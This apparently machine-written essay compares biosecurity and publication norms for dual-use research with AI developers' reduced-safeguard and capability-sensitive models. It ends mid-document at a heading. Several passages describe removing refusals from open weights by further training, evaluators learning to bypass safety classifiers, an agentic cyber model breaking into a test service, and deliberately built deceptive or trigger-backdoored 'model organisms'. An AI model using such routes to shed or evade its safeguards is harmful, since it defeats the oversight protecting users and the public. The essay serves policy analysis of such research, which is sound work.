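# Dual-use research norms and the release of reduced-safeguard AI models

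## What counts as a reduced-safeguard model version, and what dual-use norms govern

Dual-use research is legitimate work that someone could also use to cause harm, such as a study of how a virus spreads or of a flaw in software that banks rely on. Over decades, biologists, journal editors and computer-security researchers have developed rules for who may do such work, what may be published and who may hold what it produces. AI developers now have a related problem with reduced-safeguard versions of their models, which are versions whose refusals, filters or monitoring they have deliberately removed or weakened. They make these versions partly because nobody can measure what a model can do while it refuses to try, and partly because people who defend computer networks need help with tasks that look exactly like attacks.

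OpenAI, for example, set out three access levels for security work in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026). Its general model, GPT-5.5, came in a default version for everyone and a more permissive one for security workers vetted under a scheme named Trusted Access for Cyber. A separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, went in limited preview to defenders of critical infrastructure. The announcement includes two linked requests. The first was for working code to exploit a published flaw in web software, so that a defender could check that a repair holds. The default version either flagged the conversation as a possible security risk or declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected installations. The trusted-access version wrote the code, along with a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. The second request was to run that code against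 a live machine. The trusted-access version declined, while GPT-5.5-Cyber broke into the test service and returned details of the system as proof.

What separated the refusal from the break-in was mostly permission. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber primarily to be more permissive on security tasks, intended no significant gain in skill, and did not expect it to beat ordinary GPT-5.5 on every security test. (Two examples that the company picked itself cannot show how reliably the levels hold, but they do make clear what the levels are for.)

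Its successor is instead a capability-sensitive version, meaning one whose release is risky because of what it can do, whatever its safeguards. *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI's announcement of 5 November 2026, presents a model that is better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities and is also trained to stay within the scope researchers set. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company first offered it to a small number of approved customers because of the damage it could do in the wrong hands.

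A model can both lack safeguards and have dangerous capabilities, but the two properties need separate names, because missing safeguards matter little on a model that cannot do much harm. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) makes this point with a grid of cases. A model that readily complies with dangerous requests may still be safe to deploy if tests of the unrestricted version find no dangerous capabilities. The paper also cautions that testers cannot always draw out everything a model can do, so a clean result gives only a lower bound on the risk.

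### The versions at issue

Developers can train refusals into a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, or run a separate safety classifier that scans requests or answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Reduced-safeguard versions differ largely in which of these the developer has changed.

A helpful-only model is one that a developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Sometimes it is an early version of a model, saved before the safety work began. But Bowen and colleagues note that developers may train for helpfulness and refusal together, in which case no such version exists and someone has to build the helpful-only model specially for testing. This matters for any norm about hazardous research because the developer is then creating a hazardous model that would not otherwise have existed.

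Other versions keep the trained-in refusals but drop some of the filters. The AI developer Anthropic sells one Claude model under two names. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two have the same weights. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards that block risky tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted people and organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the current pair.

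Mythos is not a helpful-only model, although the system card is inconsistent about this. One passage describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards, while another describes its safeguards as more permissive. The second description fits the test results better, since Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta had also used a loose label, reporting security tests on models "without guardrails" that still refused requests, and that Anthropic's older phrase "low-refusal" came with no indication of how low. A rule that attaches conditions to a category of model needs a clear definition of that category, which company labels don't yet provide.

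GPT-5.5-Cyber belongs to a further group, models that a developer has trained to be permissive in one field. This training changes the weights, so the model's file differs from the public model's. The difference between Fable and Mythos must lie outside the weights, so anyone who stole the public product's weights would also have the restricted product's weights.

Researchers also deliberately train models to misbehave, for example to deceive, or to act normally until a trigger appears and then do something harmful. They do this to study how such behaviour arises and whether further training removes it. These models don't fit the label "reduced-safeguard" well, because the researcher has added a fault rather than left out a protection, as the maker of a helpful-only model does. A small model with a planted fault may be of no use to an attacker. The greater concern is that someone might deploy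 it without knowing about the fault, or reuse the training method to cause harm.

Biological models raise the opposite difficulty, because one trained on pathogen data may be capability-sensitive without anyone having removed anything. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, defines them as models trained on substantial quantities of biological data, or able to manipulate such data in a meaningful way. Many take in genetic sequences or protein structures instead of sentences, so there is no conversation in which they could refuse a request. It is hard to say how sensitive these models are. The paper matches the known categories of worrying biology research to examples of what a model might do, and only one of those examples had been fully realised and validated in the laboratory. Pannu and colleagues also knew of no published outside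 assessment of the biosecurity risks of models trained on sequence or structure data. They ask for models to be compared with what people can already do using existing tools such as search engines, and the harm that a release adds beyond that baseline is its marginal risk.

### Access that a developer can withdraw, and access it cannot

The same version can be a modest or a large hazard, depending on how people access it. Most commercial models run on the company's own servers, where the company can log requests and answers, limit what an account may do, or close it. With open weights, the developer releases the model's parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) argue in *Position Paper* that nobody can then retract the copies, so a single bad decision creates a risk everywhere and indefinitely, and that decision-makers can no longer see who is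 using the model or for what.

Open weights also tend to erase the distinction between a safeguarded model and a reduced-safeguard one. A classifier on the developer's servers doesn't protect copies that run elsewhere. Bowen and colleagues observe that users can also remove trained-in refusals from downloaded weights with further training. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model with its refusals intact is therefore close to publishing the version without them.

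Closing an account only partly reverses server access, however, because users keep any exploit code the model has already given them, and testers with deep access keep what they have learned. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that evaluators who can retrain a model and study its classifiers would learn how to bypass them, and that this knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. Model weights can also be stolen, and Bowen and colleagues single out organisations that keep unrestricted weights for research as especially exposed.

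### The vocabulary of dual-use research

"Dual use" on its own is too broad to regulate, since most of biology and nearly all of computer security would qualify. The working category has been dual-use research of concern (DURC), which is legitimate research whose results others could readily misuse to cause serious harm. The official US definition, which Pannu and colleagues quote, covers only work that somebody could misuse directly, with serious and widespread effects on people's health and safety. "Directly" is probably the important word, because it excludes the large body of knowledge that might help a malicious person only after much further work.

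Gain-of-function research is a narrower term for a kind of experiment, and people use it in two senses. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) uses the broad sense, in which a gain of function is any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. Such mutations happen in nature all the time, and much of the research is uncontroversial, but people disagree about work that makes pathogens more dangerous.

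American policy now calls that contested part dangerous gain-of-function research. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, defines the category, as Executive Order 14292 had directed. Research in this category must seek or achieve one of seven outcomes, or carry a substantial risk of doing so, and it must be capable of causing significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes include greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and the revival of an extinct agent. The new policy replaced the 2024 rules on DURC and enhanced pathogens, so federal oversight of American biology is no longer based on the DURC category, though the older literature uses the term often.

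The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from spreading true information. The U.S. government counts such hazards among the societal consequences that can make an experiment dangerous, and Pannu and colleagues consider them critical for AI models with biological knowledge. The concept fits models imperfectly. A paper contains a fixed amount of information, so an editor can read it and cut a dangerous method before publication, but a model produces information on request, some of it wrong, and nobody can read all of it beforehand. A model that acts as an agent may not need to inform anybody. GPT-5.5-Cyber broke into the test machine itself instead of explaining to its user how to do it. In that respect a model resembles laboratory equipment or a hired expert at least as much as it resembles a publication.

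The biology rules mostly do not cover AI models. The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including the development of models that design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government lists as being of concern. Its restrictions apply when a researcher proposes to make the agent that the computer designed. For now, this policy does not require developers to apply the biologists' norms to their models, and those who do are reasoning by analogy.

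### Doing the work, publishing it, handing it over

Norms about hazardous research regulate three acts: a researcher doing the work, a researcher or journal publishing the findings, and anyone handing over what was made, such as a virus sample, attack code or model weights. People often conflate these acts when they argue about AI models.

The U.S. government regulates doing the work, publishing it, and handing it over with very unequal force. Federal agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function research, and a scientist whose project may have become such research must halt and report within 24 hours. On publishing, the government mostly advises. Editors "could consider" a more stringent review, and authors describe their precautions if the journal asks. Other laws largely govern handing the work over. The policy leaves in place existing regulations on dangerous pathogens and toxins and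 on exports, and adds only that a project's risk-reduction plan should cover transfers of technology. In computer security, by contrast, the main norm is coordinated disclosure, which concerns publication and its timing. The finder of a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it and publishes after a fix or a deadline.

A company can build a reduced-safeguard version of a model and report on it without settling who else may use it. Anthropic made a helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 and ran it through a simulated influence campaign, then published the result in its system card without giving readers the variant. The variant scored within the range for one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test looked saturated and used simulated people as targets. Separately, Anthropic gives outside evaluators versions of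 its models to test, with harmlessness training, without it, or both.

Posting a model's weights publishes the work and hands over the model at the same time, much as posting working attack code releases both a security finding and a tool. A norm that favours open publication of results doesn't settle whether anyone should do both at once.

### Evaluators and users

Companies give these versions to two kinds of outsiders. Vetted evaluators, approved by the developer or a government, measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. Vetted users get a more permissive model for other work, such as securing a hospital's network or developing a vaccine, under what companies call trusted access.

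People easily confuse access for testing a model with access for using it. Kembery and colleagues put trusted auditors and industry partnerships in a single item when they list the groups among whom a developer might divide access. The term "red teaming" adds to the confusion because it is used for both activities. OpenAI names "authorized red teaming" among the uses of GPT-5.5-Cyber, where the red team uses the model to attack a computer system, whereas an evaluator's red teaming targets the model itself.

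Evaluators and vetted users also receive different kinds of access. Evaluators may get helpful-only models with the classifiers disabled, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator could use one to help with a cyberattack. Vetted users generally get a narrower reduction in safeguards. Under Trusted Access for Cyber, for example, OpenAI still blocks credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on third parties' systems. But users may keep the permissive model indefinitely, while an evaluation ends, sometimes within days. OpenAI also expects to broaden access over time.

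The justifications for evaluator and user access also differ. Evaluators produce knowledge about the model, which can inform the decision whether to release it and to whom. User access is justified only if the work people do with the model is worth the risk. A norm that supports evaluator access may therefore have little bearing on user access. The question is how far the older norms of biology, publishing and computer security support giving reduced-safeguard and capability-sensitive versions to vetted evaluators while withholding them from the public, and on what conditions.

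## How funders review gain-of-function research

Governments control risky pathogen research largely through grants. An agency that pays for an experiment can demand a review before the work starts, attach conditions to the money and take the money back if the researchers break those conditions. The United States has rewritten its rules every few years since 2012, often after a scare. In Senate testimony, Wolinetz (2024) described the country's approach as evolving in real time as new threats emerged. An AI developer looking for a procedure to copy therefore has several versions to choose from. The choice matters because the 2017 rules let a committee approve the making of a more dangerous pathogen, while the July 2026 rules don't.

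### From lists of pathogens to a ban

In 2012 the Obama administration required federal agencies to check the projects they funded for dual-use research of concern. The policy came during an argument over two studies in which scientists had made bird flu spread between ferrets. Agencies used two lists. One named 15 agents and toxins, including anthrax, Ebola and the reconstructed 1918 flu virus. The other named seven kinds of experimental effect, such as making an agent resistant to treatment. Agencies looked more closely at projects that matched both lists. In 2014 the government extended the duty to universities, which had to set up committees to identify such projects and agree with the funder on a plan to reduce the risk.

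A researcher can check a list in a minute, but a list misses whatever its writers didn't think of. The 2012 list, for example, contained no coronavirus.

In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, lifted the pause in December 2017, when its parent department adopted a framework for "potential pandemic pathogens". These are agents likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to make many of them seriously ill. A department committee had to review any project that would create an enhanced version of such a pathogen before NIH could fund it.

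The committee applied eight criteria. It required that independent experts had judged the science sound, that the pathogen was a credible source of a future human pandemic, that the benefits justified the risks, and that no safer method could answer the same question equally well. The laboratory had to show that it could do the work safely and respond to an accident, and the researchers had to be likely to communicate their results responsibly. The type of funding had to allow continuing oversight, and the project had to be ethically justifiable.

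By early 2023 the committee had reviewed only three projects. Few scientists may have wanted to do such work, or risky projects may never have reached the committee, because the funding agency decided which proposals to refer and the definition required both high transmissibility and high virulence. The government's biosecurity advisers thought the definition was too narrow. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that the advisers proposed also reviewing work on pathogens with low fatality rates, because Covid did enormous damage despite killing a small share of the people it infects. The advisers also discussed software that could find ways to make a pathogen spread faster.

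In May 2024 the US government put dual-use research and pandemic pathogens under one policy. More studies would need special review, though fewer than under an earlier proposal, according to *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* report carried by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. COGR, an association of research universities, warned of substantial new burdens on researchers and administrators. Experts wrote in a newspaper article, summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, that the policy was the "clearest set of rules in the world" for this kind of science. They also pointed to two gaps: the policy covered only federally funded research, and the government still had to set rules for computational tools such as AI.

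The 2024 policy took effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14292. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, but they took more than fourteen months.

Meanwhile, NIH had to find and stop "dangerous gain-of-function research" as the order defined it. University of Maine's *New NIH “Dangerous Gain-of-Function” Research Requirements for Notification, Suspension, or Termination* (2025) quotes the opening of the definition, which covers research on a disease-causing agent or toxin "by enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility". The order narrowed this to work that could have significant consequences for society and that sought or achieved one of seven outcomes. The government largely kept those outcomes in 2026. NIH suspended dozens of grants. ASM (2025), the former American Society for Microbiology, protested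 on behalf of 40 organisations that some of the suspended work was essential to public health. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects were paused, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

### The policy of July 2026

Federal agencies may now not fund dangerous gain-of-function research at all. The director of NIH, Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, called this the first explicit prohibition. The definition has two parts, and a project must meet both. The first part is a list of outcomes that the U.S. government considers dangerous:

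1. making the harmful effects of a biological agent worse, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life;
2. disrupting a helpful immune response to the agent, or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
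5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
7. creating or reviving an eradicated or extinct agent.

The second part is that the research could have "significant negative societal consequences", meaning substantial harm to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security, the environment or a similar critical area. The threshold is not especially high. A surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system would count, and so could trade losses in an important farm commodity.

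Whether research is banned or only reviewed depends mainly on how likely it is to lead to one of the seven outcomes. The ban applies to research that seeks or achieves such an outcome, or has a "substantial risk" of achieving it. Research counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research if experts would expect such an outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood" and not just regard it as technically possible. Agencies may fund potential cases after a special review. The government attaches no numbers to "substantial risk" or "non-trivial likelihood".

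Suppose a laboratory wants to grow tuberculosis bacteria in the presence of a new drug to learn which mutations let them survive. The experiment is meant to produce drug resistance, so it meets the third item on the list. Reasonable scientists could still disagree about whether the ban applies. They would have to judge whether the resistant bacteria could cause significant harm to society, and how much weight to give a footnote in which the government says that benefits for medical countermeasures should be weighed against the harm.

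Before applying for money, the researcher in charge must determine whether the project meets either definition and attest to the answer in writing. If the project might meet one, the researcher and a review committee at the institution write an initial risk-benefit analysis to go with the application. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest in the project. The government encourages institutions to add members from the local community. A separate official at the institution certifies that the application is accurate.

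If the agency is interested in the proposal, the researcher and the committee write a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk-mitigation plan. The mitigation plan must describe changes to the experiment that ensure no dangerous gain-of-function research takes place, and the government adds that it is not a plan for carrying out dangerous or even potentially dangerous work. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that agencies may fund potential cases after review. The review is probably meant to confirm that a doubtful project, once redesigned, is no longer dangerous. That would make it stricter than the 2017 committee's review, which could accept a danger if the knowledge was worth it.

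A single review body for the whole government then examines the file. It should finish within 90 days "to the extent practicable", and its procedures must allow for a 30-day review in emergencies or where national security is at stake. The funding agencies set up the body and its members include officials, although the government calls it an independent third party. It only makes recommendations, and the funding agency decides. Its independence rests mainly on the publication of its members' names, a ban on conflicts of interest and an annual public report. Even so, it is a step away from the 2017 arrangement, in which the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether anyone else should review it.

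In any system of self-assessment, a project that nobody flags never reaches a reviewer. To catch such projects, the government requires agencies to look for risky proposals that applicants have failed to identify, and it allows the review body to audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year. There is no minimum, so the body could audit none and still comply.

An institution or researcher who breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for life-sciences money for up to five years. A violation by one scientist may count against the employer. Recipients must also accept that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them. This wording comes from the False Claims Act, the main American law against defrauding the government. A researcher can be penalised for failing to recognise that an experiment has turned dangerous, as well as for concealing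 it. Researchers in doubt therefore have much more reason to flag or drop a project than to argue that it is acceptable.

### Which deadlines have passed

The government gave itself 90 days from 20 July to set up the review body, 120 days for agencies to issue guidance, and 180 days for institutions to have their committees in place. Those periods end on 18 October 2026, 17 November 2026 and 16 January 2027. (Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, counts from the public release on 28 July instead, which moves each date by eight days.)

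The first two deadlines have passed, though it is unclear whether officials met them. The third has not yet passed. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which announced the policy, said the suspension would end as soon as the guidance and the review body both existed. A later status page, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, which dates from some time after 19 August, still listed all the flagged work as paused and gave no date for its release. The government's text gives agencies 120 days for guidance in one place and 180 in another. Until the guidance and the review body are both in place, scientists cannot resume a paused project, even one that may turn out to be harmless.

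### Breadth and preparedness

Microbiologists' main complaint is that they can't tell what the rules cover. ASM (2026) called the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research ambiguous, the definitions broad and the penalty for a violation high. Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter rules and who cautiously welcomed the 2025 order, said the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Society of Environmental Journalists, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The immunologist Gigi Gronvall told reporters that the policy is meant to discourage all research connected with infectious disease, according to an account carried by Huxiu.

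Critics also expect the ban to leave the country less ready for an epidemic. Allen Segal of ASM argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should pay for safer facilities and better training rather than risk banning research used to detect, prevent and treat illness. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the infection-control consultant Brenna Doran asked what gap another committee would fill and who would choose its members.

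The U.S. government replies that the policy is not intended to impede basic or applied research, that it does not prohibit medical countermeasures, and that it replaces several complex and subjective policies with one clear standard. HHS, the health department, promised to keep supporting vaccines, treatments and diagnostics.

This reply only partly answers the objection. The assurances concern the purpose of research, but the ban depends on what an experiment produces, and a project to develop a tuberculosis drug may need resistant tuberculosis. It is also difficult to accept that there is a single clear standard when it depends so heavily on "substantial risk" and "significant" consequences, and nobody has put a figure on either. But the paused tuberculosis projects are weaker evidence against the new policy than they look, because NIH stopped them in 2025, before the government had planned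 an independent body to examine doubtful cases. If a sensible review body is set up, it could allow many of them to resume.

The critics' argument about preparedness is harder to judge, because there is no record of the pandemics that reviews prevented or of the vaccines that nobody developed because a funder refused the grant.

### British funders

Wellcome, a large charitable foundation, and the public research councils that now form part of UK Research and Innovation have long used a lighter procedure. In 2005 Wellcome and two of the councils agreed a joint policy on the misuse of research. They added a question about misuse to their application forms and gave referees and funding committees guidance on raising and handling concerns, so the people who judge the quality of the science also consider its risks. The funders did not draw up a list of forbidden outcomes or create a national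 board.

A British applicant therefore faces less paperwork and less fear of a ruinous mistake, but the system relies heavily on candid answers and alert referees. It works partly because British safety law provides another check. Laboratories must assess the risks of work with genetically modified organisms and notify the regulator of the riskier kinds, whoever funds the work.

The American ban is mostly limited to federally funded research. Institutions that take federal life-sciences funding must also report dangerous research they do with non-federal money. Those that take none are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the procedure, and warned that failing to do so may affect their eligibility for future funding. The U.S. government concedes that stopping all such research would need a new statute. Private funders can adopt a norm without a statute, as Wellcome has done.

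### The exemption for computational work

The July 2026 rules exempt most purely computational research, so scientists can generally design a more transmissible virus on a computer without oversight until they plan to make it.

That is a defensible place to put the barrier, because a virus that exists only on a computer can't infect anyone, and laboratories and DNA suppliers are easier to watch than computers. Some leaders of AI companies have pressed for control at the same point. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had signed an open letter the month before, calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping for online orders of synthetic DNA. They warned that AI could erode the knowledge barriers that have kept would-be attackers from obtaining biological weapons.

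But the exemption fits awkwardly with the rest of the policy. Researchers must consider "informational" risks when they assess a project, yet a working design for a more dangerous virus, a clear information hazard, is exempt as long as nobody proposes to build it. Anyone who then built the virus with private money, or in a country with other rules, would be outside the system.

The White House science office will convene a planned interagency group on AI. The policy directs the group to "monitor advancements" where biology and AI meet. This is a smaller job than Nextgov reports, which describes an oversight body that will review how people develop and use the technology. The policy sets no deadline, names no members and gives the group no power to stop anything. Biosecurity advisers were already discussing the problem in 2022, so progress has been slow.

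### A helpful-only model before the reviewers

A university laboratory with an NIH grant might train a capable language model to stop refusing requests, to find out how much the model could help someone grow a dangerous virus. Because the work is purely computational, the researcher could truthfully attest that it is not dangerous gain-of-function research, and the review would end at the first step. An AI company that did the same work with its own money would not have to fill in the attestation form.

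If a government applied the same steps to AI models, it would need to find equivalents for the outcomes, and some have closer equivalents than others. Removing a model's refusals has a good deal in common with making a pathogen resistant to drugs, because the model can do what it could do before but the usual protection against it no longer works. It bears little resemblance to reviving an extinct virus.

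The test of consequences to society is harder to apply, because the researcher has to judge how much harm the model could do before making the version needed to measure it. This is less of a problem in virology, where scientists can often reason from related strains. An AI developer can similarly reason from its previous model, and if that model was already close to a dangerous threshold, experts would surely see more than a trivial chance that the next one will cross it. A small or old model would pass easily, but a developer answering honestly about a leading model before testing would usually say "potential".

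The developer would then need a committee of at least five experts without a conflict of interest. A university can usually find people with no stake in a colleague's project, but an AI company would struggle to find them among its own staff, since most employees benefit if the model is released on time.

The project would probably fail at the risk-mitigation plan. The plan must redesign the work so that it produces nothing dangerous, and researchers can't use a helpful-only model to measure a danger that has been removed from it. Applied literally, the 2026 approach would rule out the most informative tests on the models that most need them.

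The eight criteria of 2017 give a different and, for this purpose, better result. Reviewers would have to look for a safer method that works equally well, such as talking the ordinary version out of its refusals or testing a weaker model. Bowen and colleagues' warning about underestimated capabilities suggests that both alternatives may often be unreliable, and in those cases the helpful-only version would meet that criterion. Reviewers would also need evidence that whoever holds the model can keep it secure and deal with an accident. A developer or a vetted evaluator could try to provide this evidence, but the general public can't, because no one can inspect the security of everyone who might download a file. The 2017 criteria therefore support access for evaluators who can show competence and count against public release, without requiring a ban on the research.

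Two practical problems would remain. A 90-day review is tolerable for a laboratory project that will run for years, but it is very long for AI model development, and even the 30-day version could take longer than the evaluation itself. The penalties would also do little, because losing federal research grants for five years is a disaster for a university department but a minor matter for a company funded by customers and investors. A rule for AI developers would have to be enforced through a statute or through contracts with customers they need.

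### "AI gain-of-function"

People on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two discussion sites that many AI safety researchers use, disagree about whether making a dangerous model in order to test it is gain-of-function research. They apply the phrase to removing a model's refusals, training a model hard on a dangerous task to see how good it could get, and building what researchers at Anthropic in 2023 called "model organisms", models deliberately given a fault such as deceptiveness.

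People who accept the comparison between gain-of-function research and work on reduced-safeguard AI models mean it as a criticism. They argue that in each case a researcher makes something more hazardous and justifies it by the knowledge it will produce. The researcher and the employer get the credit, while everybody shares the risk of a leak or theft. The people who want to do the experiment also generally decide whether it is safe. Publishing the method may help someone who wants the dangerous model for its own sake, and learning how to draw out a model's full abilities is similar to learning how to make it more capable. Virologists heard most of these arguments long before AI researchers did, and some critics add that the promised benefits of enhancing viruses have been slow to appear.

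Defenders of the work say the analogy fails because a model has its abilities whether or not a developer tests it without its refusals, while a more transmissible flu virus may never exist if a virologist decides not to make it. If the developer skips the test, the company may well release the model anyway, and the first people to get round the refusals will be outsiders who don't report what they find. A model organism is also usually a small model that could do little damage even if it escaped. And a stolen model normally needs someone to run it, whereas a virus can infect a laboratory worker and spread on its own.

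The defenders have the stronger argument when the test only uncovers an ability the model already has and the developer will release the model anyway. Their argument is weaker if the developer can still hold the model back, because the hazard then also depends on the developer's choice. It is weaker still for a model that acts as an agent, because the model may do things its testers did not intend.

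American regulators include drug resistance on their list, even though resistant bacteria are not necessarily more virulent, because the harm depends on people's ability to stop an agent as well as on its strength. By that standard, making a helpful-only version of a highly capable model counts as gain-of-function research, even if removing refusals adds no capability. Training a model on pathogen data to see how dangerous it could become also counts, and is the closest comparison, since the training may create an ability that no version of the model had before. Training a small model to lie would probably not count, because it is unlikely to have serious consequences for society.

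## How journals decide whether to publish dual-use work

A funder can refuse to pay for an experiment before anyone does it, but a journal editor usually sees the work after it is finished. If the work produced a modified virus, for example, the virus already exists and its makers know how they made it, so the editor can only influence how many other people find out. Leading journals have had a common policy on dual-use papers since 2003 and have almost never used it to refuse one.

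The policy followed the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters sent soon afterwards. In January 2003 a group of editors, scientists and government officials met in Washington to discuss whether journals might be helping terrorists. Thirty-two people, including the editors of *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*, signed the Journal Editors and Authors Group's resulting *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003). They agreed that some information is too dangerous to print, although they could not "capture it with lists or definitions". The statement says that when an editor concludes that the potential harm of publishing outweighs the potential benefit to society, "the paper should be modified, or not be published".

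The signatories also promised to publish work in enough detail for others to reproduce it. This is hard to reconcile with the first promise, because an attacker needs much the same details as a laboratory checking the result. The statement has no rule for choosing between the two promises, and the signatories left each journal to design its own review.

*Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the more thorough reviews, run by the American Society for Microbiology (ASM). Software searches every manuscript sent to the society's 16 journals for worrying terms, including the names on the US government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Staff or reviewers also work through a set of questions about possible misuse. If either check raises a concern, the manuscript goes to the journal's editor-in-chief, who may pass it to a committee that includes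 current and former members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), the US government's expert panel on the misuse of biology. The editor then publishes the paper, asks for changes or rejects it.

Other publishers have similar but simpler processes. Springer's policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, lets editors send a manuscript to reviewers who assess only the risk of misuse. Springer declines papers whose risks outweigh any benefit. It may also retract or remove a paper after publication, though readers could already have saved copies by then.

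### Few flags and almost no refusals

*Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) reports that after ASM adopted the 2003 guidance, its editors sent three manuscripts out of a sample of 16,000 for extra security review. The Nature Publishing Group flagged 28 of the 74,000 biology papers it received between 2005 and 2008 and refused none of them on security grounds. As of February 2023, ASM had never refused or redacted a paper over dual-use concerns. Editors also eventually chose to publish in each of the famous controversies listed in *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, which involved papers on the rebuilt 1918 flu virus, two kinds of bird flu, and the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox.

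Rappert doubts that journals receive very little dangerous work, because the United States put billions of dollars into biodefence research after 2001, much of it for the kind of study that ought to raise concern. He suspects the problem is how reviewers look for danger and weigh it, and notes that little is published about the outcomes of reviews. Many editors were also not looking for dual-use work. *One Study, Two Paths* reports a survey of life-science journals in which only 7.7% of the 155 respondents had a written dual-use policy. One editor had handled dual-use manuscripts but had never heard the term.

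Preprints, which are papers posted online before journal review, provide a rough check on the low counts. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 papers on bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology, and found 2,361 that contained words from official control lists. They used a language model, GPT-4.1, to score the 1,000 most recent of these, and it flagged 114 under at least one category of dual-use research of concern. If those 1,000 are typical of the 2,361, about one in 200 of all the preprints searched would be flagged, more than ten times the rate at the Nature group.

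The comparison is weak evidence. No expert checked the flags on a large scale, and when Sharma and colleagues gave the screened papers to a second model, the average score fell from 1.16 to 0.19 out of 5. Abstracts also rarely contain the details that would help an attacker. The flags probably measure how many people work on worrying subjects rather than how many papers are dangerous.

Counting refusals understates what editors do. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* reports that editors usually ask authors for more detail about their safety precautions and often publish an editorial on the work's value alongside the paper. These additions may reassure readers, but they leave the dangerous method in print. The US government's advisers have asked journals to remove such a method only once, and the attempt failed within four months.

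### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but by May 2012 it had killed 357 of the 604 people known to have caught it. Nobody knew whether it could ever spread easily between mammals until 2011, when two NIH-funded laboratories found that it could. Gottron and Shea (2012) describe what each laboratory did in *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*.

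Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison took the H1N1 virus that caused the 2009 pandemic and replaced one of its proteins with a modified version from bird flu. The hybrid passed between ferrets in separate cages. Flu researchers use ferrets because they catch the disease much as people do. The virus did not kill the animals, and existing vaccines and drugs worked against it.

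Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam began with H5N1 itself. They modified the virus, infected a ferret with it, used virus from that ferret to infect another, and repeated this until the virus could spread between cages on its own. This took only five mutations, all of which had already been found in wild bird flu, though not together.

Kawaoka sent his paper to *Nature* and Fouchier sent his to *Science*. NSABB read both in the autumn of 2011 and concluded unanimously that the journals should print the main finding but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. Its members later explained that they had found the possible harm "unusually high" and had never before given such advice about work in the life sciences (statement reprinted in Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian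 Influenza*, 2013).

HHS passed the advice to the journals in December. It could only ask them to follow it, since it has no authority over publishers, and in 2005 it had failed to sway a journal over a paper on botulinum. According to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, the editors agreed in principle to cut the papers if the government created a way for researchers and health officials who needed the full versions to get them. In January the two teams and other flu researchers also paused work on transmissible H5N1, initially for 60 days but eventually for about a year.

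#### Why the sharing scheme failed

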